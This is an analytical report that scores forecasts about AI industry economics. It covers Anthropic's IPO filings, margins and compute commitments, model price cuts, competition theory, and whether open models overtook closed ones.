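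Agrawal's method shows which sellers have received money, including money that investors and cloud companies spent in the hope of future demand. Exponential View's method shows how customers' own spending is divided. A forecast that "chips will capture most of the revenue" therefore looks right on Agrawal's numbers but wrong on Exponential View's, where hosting and chips together get less than a third. For claims about past profit, Agrawal's method is closer to what companies report, while Exponential View's is better for judging whether customers could support those profits without new investment.

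Customers still spend little on AI compared with everything else they buy. Even among the companies that spend most, AI is a "rounding error" in the accounts, according to the Exponential View report that DeLong quotes in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. That leaves room for growth, but it also means few customers have yet had to decide whether AI is worth a large part of their budget.

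Estimates of customer spending are also uncertain. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach compared three widely cited figures for business spending on AI in 2025 and found that the largest was 40 times the smallest. Dubach didn't think any of them was wrong. Some analysts count only revenue companies have recorded, while others use annualized sales claims or include ordinary cloud spending. A forecast of "AI revenue" that doesn't define the term could be off by more than a factor of ten and still be supported by some statistic.

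Agrawal expects the order of the layers to reverse eventually, with applications at the top, as he says happened in every earlier technology boom. He has a stake in this view because he has invested in OpenAI and the application company Glean. Revenue has recently moved in the direction he expects. Nvidia's revenue was about 41 times Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2025 and about 7 times Anthropic's a year later. Profit hasn't yet shifted in the same way, although SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that value is moving from infrastructure to model developers.

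### Whose money pays for the chips

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, doubts that chip makers' profits are secure. He told Fortune in August 2026 that their margins are real but "paid for out of capital raised by the layer losing money." In his view, the most profitable companies in the chain depend on the least profitable ones continuing to grow or raise funds. If financing slows, chip orders should fall, and chip makers' profits with them.

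OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit this description. The company took in $13.07 billion and spent about $34 billion, so revenue covered 38% of its costs and investors covered the rest. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, which means OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all of its customers. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, larger than the operating shortfall because of items outside its operations.

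The argument fits other buyers less well. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for chips with profits from retail, advertising and software. That money doesn't come from AI customers either, but it is less likely to disappear when investors lose interest. Anthropic also covered its costs in cash in the first half of 2026. It collected $3.93 billion from operations and spent $482 million on capital projects, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

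Slok's warning was therefore fair about OpenAI in 2025, but it only partly describes the industry in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has also roughly tripled since 2025, to a run-rate above $40 billion, but without its 2026 costs we can't tell whether its losses have shrunk.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is the only large independent model developer whose accounts come from a public share offering, so the scoring relies heavily on its numbers. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and then amended it several times. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

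Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

The revenue and operating results below, in billions of dollars, come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which examines the first amendment in detail. First-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures. The adjusted figures are approximate because they are partly based on rounded margins.

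| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

In the first half, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. It made a profit in the second quarter but had a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

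Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes the donation charge and the cost of paying employees in shares. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this profit was 15% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. Excluding the donation charge is reasonable because it is unusual and didn't use cash that quarter. Share-based pay is harder to justify excluding because employees receive it regularly and it dilutes other owners. Excluding only the donation charge gives an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

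Because the result ranges from a 3% loss to a 15% profit depending on the adjustment, a forecast that model developers would "be profitable by 2026" could be scored as right or wrong. The verdicts use the unadjusted result unless the forecaster specified another measure.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor measure of how its business performed. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, even though it didn't pay out that money. The same effect caused most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter.

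Computing is the largest real cost. Anthropic's reported ratio of revenue to computing cost was about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, so the company paid more for computing than it earned in revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 the ratio was 2.08, with $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of computing. It reportedly fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, which implies a computing bill of about $9.9 billion. Computing costs therefore rose by roughly 76% in three months, while revenue rose by 47%.

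Expensive short-term contracts explain part of the fall. If Anthropic replaces them with cheaper long-term capacity, as it expects to, the ratio should recover. Price cuts had a smaller effect. Nolan reported that cheaper new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4% of the quarter's sales.

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October. It annualized 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Nobody outside the company has verified the data. The run rate is more than double the $33.2 billion of revenue Anthropic recorded in the first nine months of the year, but the two figures are compatible because third-quarter revenue was already running at $68 billion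 a year. The October figure requires further growth of about 19%.

### What the 85% margin can count

Soon after the prospectus appeared, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presented a much more flattering figure. The 85% margin can't account for all computing costs, which took 48% of revenue in the second quarter and left at most 52% before salaries and other costs. An 85% margin in that quarter would allow for only $1.7 billion of costs, so it would have to exclude at least $3.9 billion of the $5.6 billion computing bill.

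The most likely explanation is that the 85% counts only the computing used to answer paying customers' requests, not training, research or free use. This is an inference from the size of the numbers, not a definition from Anthropic. If it is correct, each additional paid request brings in several times what it costs to serve. That would be strong evidence that competition has not yet pushed prices down to the cost of inference, though it wouldn't show that customers pay enough to cover the cost of developing the next model.

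Other margin estimates are much lower. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's gross margin on GPT-5 at about 30% after computing costs, and stressed that the model's profitability depended on which margin was used. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 85%.

### Profit earned and spending committed

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has ever earned. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion in the November filing covered by EconoTimes, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

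These are future costs, so they don't reduce the profit Anthropic has reported, but they limit its choices. Tully counted seven large contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that amount even if it doesn't need the capacity. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have no such obligation.

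If Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's pace of $81 billion a year, the payments due in the first 12 months would take up 87% of it. After that, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To keep revenue at 1.72 times that amount, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year, or two and a half times the October pace. This is a rough calculation, because payments and accounting costs don't always fall in the same year and Anthropic may buy more computing than it has committed to. Anthropic grew 47% in a single quarter and could reach $200 billion a year quickly, but it could also face very large losses if growth stopped.

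Anthropic has enough money to get through a bad year. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That is about twice its commitments for the first 12 months, but less than a sixth of its total commitments.

The same contracts look like good news for Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, for example, but Google hasn't earned that money yet and will have to build and run data centers to do so. A forecaster who cites the contract as proof that "the cloud won" is counting future sales as profit, and those sales depend on Anthropic's ability to pay.

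Anthropic's customer figures can't yet show whether its revenue will last. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Customers who were already there a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But more than nine in ten of those large accounts are new at that level, so few have been through a downturn or a serious price war as big buyers. Rapid growth shows current demand, but it doesn't show how easily these customers would switch to a rival.

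Nvidia has a longer record of profit, but nearly all of it comes from a period when customers wanted more chips than they could get. During a shortage, margins can be high whether or not a company has a lasting advantage over competitors. The difference appears only once supply catches up with demand, and through October 2026 there was no sign in Nvidia's margin that it had.

The profits that cloud companies have already reported depend on their estimates of how long their servers will last. A company that buys $60 billion of servers records a cost of $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, or $15 billion a year if it expects four. Microsoft and Alphabet both raised their estimates from four years to six before most of the AI spending began. If newer chips make today's servers uneconomic after four years, the companies will have to record the missing cost later, and they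 will have overstated some of their profits during the boom.

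## Did AI models become a commodity?

AI models have become much cheaper, several companies make comparably good ones, and programmers can change supplier in minutes. Yet the leading developers seem to charge well above the cost of answering a paying customer's request. People who predicted that models would become commodities often treated these three changes and the disappearance of that markup as a single prediction, but the three changes can happen without the markup disappearing.

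| Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The price of a fixed level of ability falls | Right | Comparable ability became 60% to 80% cheaper within weeks in mid-2026 |
| Several firms reach the frontier | Right | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had a claim to the best model |
| Customers switch easily | Partly right | Switching is easy for direct access to a model, harder for products built around one |
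| Model developers' profits vanish | Wrong for 2026, still open for a mature market | Anthropic's estimated margin on inference rose while prices fell |

The last verdict uses the margin on inference because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had a full year of operating profit to lose.

### Prices for the same ability

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the two companies' price changes between June and September 2026. In four comparisons from that list, model ability stays roughly the same. Prices are per million input tokens, then per million output tokens.

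| Comparison | Earlier price | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, same model | $1 / $6 on 26 June | $0.20 / $1.20 on 30 July | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same model | $5 / $30 on 26 June | $4 / $20 on 21 August | 20% / 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, then Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 / $50 on 1 September | $4 / $20 on 22 September | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 / $50 on 3 September | $2 / $10 on 29 September | 80% |

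The first two rows are the clearest comparisons because the model didn't change, although OpenAI announced the Sol cut for only three months. The other two rows depend on Woolf's judgment that the later, cheaper model was about as good or better. A lower price doesn't always mean that the same ability became cheaper. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of its discounted predecessor, but Woolf called its performance a "dud," and OpenAI released a better version a week later.

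Four months of intense competition are a poor guide to the yearly rate. Prices for Anthropic's Opus models cover a longer period. Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75 in August 2025, Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25 that November, and Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20 the following September. That is a 73% fall in about 13 months. Because the models also improved, the price of Opus 4.1's level of ability must have fallen further. Woolf also cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many developers' models. Its average cost per token in October 2026 was 43.3% of the April level, while total spending rose. That average reflects changes in which models people chose, so it doesn't measure the price of a fixed level of ability.

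List prices can mislead for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, and developers give a large discount on text the model has recently processed. On 1 September, Anthropic cut only this discounted price for its Fable model, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Woolf estimated that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use, which would be true only if repeated text had made up nearly all of the bill.

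Usage figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest a smaller saving. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that the firm's coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and that at least 90% of what they read is repeated text. If the share is exactly 90%, the cost per million input tokens, including the accompanying output, falls from $2.07 to $1.39, or by about a third. Fresh text is only a tenth of the input, but after the cut it costs 40 times as much per token as repeated text.

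Google also cut the price of its entry-level consumer AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). But the price of the newest and best model hasn't fallen in the same way. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and $50 for Fable 5.1 ten months later. Buyers pay far less for a model as capable as last year's, but they may pay more if they always want the best one.

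### Several firms at the frontier

In February 2023, the investor David Friedberg predicted on the All-In Podcast that people's ability to run language models and gather the data for alternatives to the leading ones would "emerge faster than we realize," according to All-In Predictions (2025), a website that collects the hosts' forecasts. Anthropic had not yet released its Claude chatbot to the public then. By 2026 it was competing with OpenAI for the lead, and Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek also sold access to capable models. Friedberg was right about new competitors, but his timing is too vague to score because he didn't say how fast people expected it to happen.

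The lead has also changed hands. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes three years in which OpenAI was mostly unchallenged, then a period in late 2025 and early 2026 when most insiders thought Anthropic had moved ahead. The newsletter now considers the contest between the two "too close to call." Google is also a contender. Epoch AI judged that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of GPT-5's release.

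Anthropic made the opposite forecast while raising money. According to VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh*, the news site TechCrunch reported in April 2023 on internal documents in which Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. In its fundraising material, Anthropic argued that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

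This claim is still unresolved because the "subsequent cycles" have barely begun. The claim allows for several leaders, so the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't refute it. The market could stay closed to newcomers without any one company winning, for example if the leaders responded to each new rival by cutting prices or releasing a better model. A fair test is whether a company outside the 2025–26 leading group, taken here as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offers the most capable model at any time before the end of 2028. Even if none does, competition within the group could keep profits low.

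### How easily customers switch

Programmers who buy direct access to a model can easily switch suppliers. Woolf notes that some coding tools have a menu for choosing the model, and that services such as OpenRouter let a program switch by changing one line of text. Woolf thinks that for these buyers, models have become "more of a commodity" with "little moat."

Sales figures suggest that customers respond to quality. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several Opus versions and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. In October, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic. But Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, so it probably didn't lose many existing customers. Slower growth could also mean that new customers chose OpenAI, or that usage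 dipped seasonally. Neither source counted how many companies switched.

The behavior of large customers matters most. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Such buyers can afford staff to test rival models and negotiate discounts. They are also more likely to have connected a model to internal documents, security rules and routine work, and they would have to redo those connections if they switched suppliers.

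Individuals can become attached to a model for less practical reasons. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* cites the campaign by ChatGPT users to keep GPT-4o, whose tone and personality they liked. OpenAI brought it back. The claim that customers switch easily is therefore partly right, and it fits programmers better than people who use a finished product.

### Price competition between identical products

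The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic argument for why easy switching should eliminate profits. As an invented example, suppose companies A and B sell identical models and each spends $2 to serve a million tokens. Customers want 100 million tokens a day in total and will pay up to $10 per million.

If both companies charge $10, they split the market and each makes a profit of $400 a day. If A drops its price to $9.90, it gets every customer and makes $790. B then has the same reason to charge $9.80. The undercutting stops at $2, because charging less would mean selling at a loss and charging more would send every customer to the rival. At that price, neither company makes a profit. Two sellers are enough to produce this result, so a market can be highly concentrated and still unprofitable.

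The argument assumes that either company could serve the whole market. In 1897, the economist Francis Edgeworth showed that capacity limits change the outcome. Suppose A and B each have enough computers for only 60 million tokens a day. If B charges $2, it sells all it can, and customers who want the other 40 million tokens must buy from A. A can charge them $10 and earn $320, so it has no reason to match B's price.

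Undercutting now makes sense only if selling 60 million tokens at the lower price earns more than $320 in profit, which requires a price above $7.33. Prices may keep moving between $7.33 and $10, but they don't fall to $2. Repeating the calculation for other capacities shows how much prices depend on scarcity.

| Capacity of each company, in millions of tokens a day | Lowest price worth charging | Each company's average daily profit |
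|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10.00 | $400 |
| 60 | $7.33 | $320 |
| 80 | $4.00 | $160 |
| 100 | $2.00 | $0 |

More efficient software adds capacity, much as new data centers do. If a model needs half as much computing per token, the same machines can serve twice as many tokens, which tends to reduce profits unless demand also grows.

A better product also protects profit. If customers think A's model is worth $3 more per million tokens than B's, A can charge almost $5 until B catches up, even if B sells at its cost of $2 and neither company has a capacity limit.

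The example also shows why falling prices are weak evidence of falling profits. If the cost of serving a million tokens drops from $2 to $1 while the price drops from $10 to $6, customers pay 40% less but the seller's gross margin rises from 80% to 83%. Testing whether competition has removed the profits requires comparing prices with costs.

### What GPT-5 earned

Epoch AI made one of the most detailed public attempts to do this. It was checking a suggestion by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that each model earns enough to pay for its own development, even though the company loses money because it is already building the next one. Epoch AI published its estimates in January 2026 and revised them in March, raising its estimate of inference costs and removing the computing for free users from the marketing budget.

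The researchers looked at everything OpenAI sold between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model. They estimated revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion, or roughly 30% of revenue. Staff cost another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and administration $0.2 billion. After these costs but before research spending, their central estimate was a loss of 5% of revenue, with a 90% range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. A deal that gives Microsoft about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would make the result worse.

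Development costs were much larger than the gross profit. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release, more than twice the gross profit it earned during the model's four months as its flagship. Including GPT-5.2 and its first few months of sales raises the gross profit to about $4 billion and the development cost to more than $7 billion. The conclusion depends on which research one assigns to which model. OpenAI will reuse some of the research behind GPT-5 in later models, and GPT-5 benefited from earlier work that the $5 billion leaves out.

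Competition hurt GPT-5 mainly by shortening the time it had to earn money. A model that earns a gross profit of $500 million a month needs ten months to recover $5 billion, and competition left GPT-5 less time than that. Epoch AI compares frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly. Developers can therefore lose money without a price war, because they have to replace each model before it has paid for itself.

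This partly supports a claim by Jason Calacanis, another host of the All-In Podcast, though he overstated it. According to All-In Predictions (2025), in early 2025 he credited the investor Gavin Baker with the idea that a language model is the fastest-depreciating asset in the world. He added, "They're not worth anything," and predicted that all of them would become open source and commoditized. Individual models do lose value within months, but customers will pay billions of dollars to a company that can keep producing competitive ones, as Anthropic's sales since then show.

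Epoch AI's 30% figure for OpenAI's margin also understates the margin on paying customers, because it counts the cost of inference for free users. Epoch AI cites press estimates that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went to serving paying users. Subtracting only the $4.5 billion from revenue of $13.1 billion gives a margin of about 66% on paying customers. Free users are OpenAI's main form of advertising, so serving them is a real expense, but that expense doesn't show that competition has pushed prices down to cost. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that neither company reviewed the analysis.

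### The case that the profits will last

Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70% since the start of the year. The starting figure fits Anthropic's projection of about 40% in December 2025, which Epoch AI mentions. The later figure is harder to check because Anthropic's filed accounts combine inference with other computing, but two other sources are consistent with it. Rolfes estimated that serving a frontier model cost $6 to $8 per million output tokens, which implies a margin of about 70% at the $25 that Anthropic then charged for Opus. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote, without giving a figure, that inference clearly had positive gross margins but that pricing was far from settled.

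Most of the increase came from lower costs. SemiAnalysis compared a recent Nvidia system with the older H100, each in its best setup. The newer system produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip, and its total cost per chip was about 70% higher, which would reduce the cost of a token by about 90%. The tests used an open DeepSeek model, so the saving for Claude may differ. Anthropic's customers also moved from its mid-priced Sonnet models to Opus, which raised the average price per token even after the Opus price cut.

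The SemiAnalysis team gives two reasons why rivals won't compete these profits away. First, customers will pay extra for the best model because its work is worth much more than the tokens cost. The team cites its own spending on Claude, which reached an annual rate of $10.95 million. Its annualized spending on all AI tokens was about 30% of what it paid its employees. The team said it would pay $150 per million input tokens and $750 per million output tokens for a faster version of Anthropic's strongest model. One research firm isn't a typical buyer, but its spending shows how much the most eager customers can be willing to pay.

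Rolfes's analysis helps explain why paying more for a model can be rational. In his example, a task costs $0.60 per attempt with Opus 4.8 and about $0.13 with Meta's Muse Spark, and each failure wastes $17 of an employee's time. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, a completed task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark. Opus's advantage depends on these success rates, which Rolfes assumed. He also assumed an 88% success rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which brought its cost to $2.62. Gemini would be cheaper than Opus if it were equally reliable, so the calculation supports charging more than a clearly weaker model does, but gives little support for charging more than an equally reliable one.

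The second reason is limited capacity, as in the Edgeworth example. Nishball and colleagues argue that computing power is so scarce that no developer can serve everyone, which removes the incentive to undercut rivals. As evidence, they note that Anthropic was turning some customers away by restricting its coding tool to subscriptions of $100 a month or more.

Events since May give some reason to doubt this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices over the summer, and on 22 September they released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Falling costs can explain part of this. Anthropic said it lowered the price of Opus 5.5 because the model needed less computing. Woolf thinks the two companies were responding to each other and that cheaper rivals added to the pressure. Without its 80% price cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4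 Pro, according to OpenAI's own chart.

Scarcity has also hurt Anthropic, because expensive short-term computing contributed to its operating loss in the third quarter. A shortage lets a model developer charge more, but it also lets the owners of computers charge the developer more. Which of them keeps the gain depends on their contracts, and the SemiAnalysis argument isn't enough to determine that.

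### The case that the profits are temporary

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, accept that developers earn good margins on inference during a shortage. They expect those margins to shrink once supply catches up and new models stop bringing large improvements. They think selling inference fits Bertrand's assumptions unusually well because the leading models perform similarly, customers can switch easily, and developers have similar costs, can serve customers anywhere, and can change prices at any time. They consider collusion unlikely because developers of slightly weaker models would undercut the agreed price.

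They also compared AI with six industries that had to build expensive infrastructure: railroads, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, competition or regulation eventually left most builders with thin profits. American railroads returned about 15% a year until 1860, but many went bankrupt after capacity caught up with demand. In the late 1990s, telecommunications capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices then collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of revenue as net profit.

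Cloud computing and chip manufacturing avoided becoming commodities. Cloud companies made it hard for customers to leave through long contracts, fees for moving data out and services that work only on their own systems. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC gained a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that an infrastructure company needs either a near-monopoly or the kind of customer lock-in that software companies have.

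The historical pattern is loose, with two exceptions in six cases, and its cause is disputed. Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation, rather than the economics of infrastructure, held down profits in railroads, electricity and telecommunications. The comparison also depends on treating AI as infrastructure. But AI resembles business software in some ways, and business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge this, so they put more weight on Bertrand's theory than on history.

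To show what thin margins would mean, they assume the industry invests $4 trillion to $8 trillion in infrastructure and has to recover it over five years from a 5% net margin. That would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy. The calculation shows that investors can't rely on volume to recover their money if margins are thin, but it doesn't show that margins will be thin, which is the point in dispute.

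Narayanan and Kapur expect developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to avoid becoming commodity suppliers by selling products and services built on their models, which are harder to compare and replace than the models themselves. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic still relied mainly on selling direct access to its models in early 2026, but its Claude Code product was growing quickly. Developers could go further by redesigning customers' work processes and selling "digital workers" that learn how each team operates. A company that relied on such a worker would lose a lot of accumulated knowledge by switching.

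However, developers would be competing with companies that already have these customer relationships. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for. Large customers may also insist on being able to move their data, and developers' attempts to build app stores around their models have so far created little loyalty.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

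A high overall margin at Anthropic wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is consistent with both views. Nishball and colleagues expect the best models to remain profitable on their own, while Narayanan and Kapur expect the profit to come from products. Separate margins for direct model access and for products such as Claude Code would be the most useful evidence, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes them.

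High margins in 2026 are also weak evidence, because both sides expect them during a shortage. A better test would begin once developers stop rationing access and no longer pay extra for short-term computing. If a developer still earned a gross margin above 60% on direct access to a leading model a year later, despite an equally capable rival, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapur's argument. If that margin fell below 20% while product margins held up, they would have been right that models would become a commodity and that developers could still profit by selling products. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they are far enough apart that a small change in margins would not reverse the result.

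Quality premiums provide earlier evidence. If Nishball and colleagues are right, a developer with the best model should be able to hold its price for many months after a cheaper model comes close in performance. The comparisons from September 2026 suggest otherwise, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered roughly the performance of their own top model for 60% to 80% less within four weeks. But the cheaper models may also have needed less computing, so the lower prices didn't necessarily reduce the developers' margins.

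Narayanan and Kapur's prediction is hard to prove wrong because it applies only when progress from expensive training runs slows, and they give no date for that. If models keep improving quickly for another decade, developers could earn large profits throughout without contradicting the prediction, though an investor would have been better off believing SemiAnalysis.

### Scored claims

Rolfes's July 2026 report contains the clearest test of any claim here. He argued that the market was splitting into premium and cheap segments, with a real price war only in the cheap one. He wrote that this view would be proved wrong if OpenAI or Anthropic cut the price of its flagship by 15% or more before 31 August. On 21 August, OpenAI cut the price of Sol, its premium model in his analysis, by at least 20%. The discount was temporary, but his test didn't exclude temporary cuts.

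He also gave a 70% probability that Anthropic would hold its price, and it did. Opus 5 launched in July at the same $5 and $25 as Opus 4.8. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.09, but Anthropic reduced the price of repeated text for Fable one day after the deadline and cut Opus prices by 20% three weeks later.

| Who | Date | Claim | Test | Verdict | Kind of reasoning | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
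| David Friedberg | February 2023 | Alternatives to the leading language models will emerge faster than people realize | New companies offer competitive models by December 2026 | Right on new competitors; too vague on speed | Technical convergence | Technology investor; no specific stake identified |
| Anthropic | April 2023 | Companies with the best models of 2025–26 will be too far ahead to catch | No company outside that group has the most capable model before the end of 2028 | Still open | Economic theory | Was raising up to $5 billion |
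| Jason Calacanis | Early 2025 | Language models are "not worth anything" and will all become open source and commoditized | Closed models bring in little revenue in 2026; later, open models replace them | Wrong on worth; still open on the rest | Technical convergence | Start-up investor; no specific stake identified |
| Nishball and colleagues | May 2026 | Rivals won't compete away the margins of frontier model developers | Direct access to leading models keeps a gross margin above 60% for a year after the computing shortage ends | Still open | Scarce input | SemiAnalysis sells research on AI costs and margins |
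| Rolfes | July 2026 | Premium models will avoid the price war | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cuts its flagship price by 15% before 31 August 2026 | Wrong | Economic theory | PitchBook sells research to investors |
| Rolfes | July 2026 | Anthropic will hold its price (70% probability) | Anthropic makes no such cut before 31 August 2026 | Right | Economic theory | PitchBook sells research to investors |
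| Narayanan and Kapur | 2026 | Competition will push the price of inference towards cost, and developers will probably earn their profits from products | Margins on direct access fall below 20% after progress from training slows, while product margins hold up | Still open | Economic theory | None identified |

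## Did open models take the market from closed ones?

On 4 May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked document in which a Google engineer argued that free, downloadable models would outcompete both Google and OpenAI. Three and a half years later, open models are only months behind the best closed ones, but companies that sell closed models still collect most of the money.

The memo was one employee's opinion. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduced it in full, and SemiAnalysis added a note disagreeing with it. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) named the author as Luke Sernau and reported that the memo had appeared inside Google in early April. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed with it. In an interview with The Verge, *Inside Google's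 big AI shuffle* (Patel, 2023), he confirmed that the memo was real and described it as part of Google's culture of debate. He expected the competitiveness of Google's researchers to bring the company to the front of the field.

### The memo's argument

The memo starts with the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta released the model in February 2023 without making its weights public, but they leaked within about a week. Anyone could then start with a capable model instead of paying to train one.

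Adapting that model was also cheap because of a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, and retraining a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 means adjusting 100 million numbers. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged, trains two thin strips of 10,000 by 5 and 5 by 10,000, which together contain only 100,000 numbers, and adds their product to the grid. Sernau put the cost of such an update at about $100. People could also combine updates, so one group could teach the model to follow instructions and another could add dialogue or reasoning.

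Many people working this way could improve a model faster than one company could. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) described the memo's main evidence, a chart in which GPT-4 graded chatbots' answers and ChatGPT's score was set at 100%. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 68%. Two weeks later a version called Alpaca reached 76%, and a week after that Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, reached 92%, one point below Google's chatbot. Sernau concluded that fast work on small models would beat slow work on giant ones.

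Sernau concluded from this that "people will not pay for a restricted model" if free ones are of comparable quality. He thought secrecy wouldn't help, because researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors. He called Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its design for free, much as Google had benefited from owning Chrome and Android. He predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its policy.

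### Small models didn't close the gap

Open models were much further behind in 2023 than the memo's chart implied. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on four tests from that period, in school mathematics, programming, trivia and general knowledge. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released two months after the leak, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The chart probably understated the gap because it relied on GPT-4 to judge chat answers, and a small model can learn to sound like ChatGPT long before it can solve the same problems. The memo called that evaluation method "suspect."

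No open model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on those tests until Llama 3.1 did in July 2024. It had 405 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as the models in the memo's chart. Meta had trained it from scratch, which Sernau had called "the hard path." Later open models needed large training runs too. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 36 times as much computing to train as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

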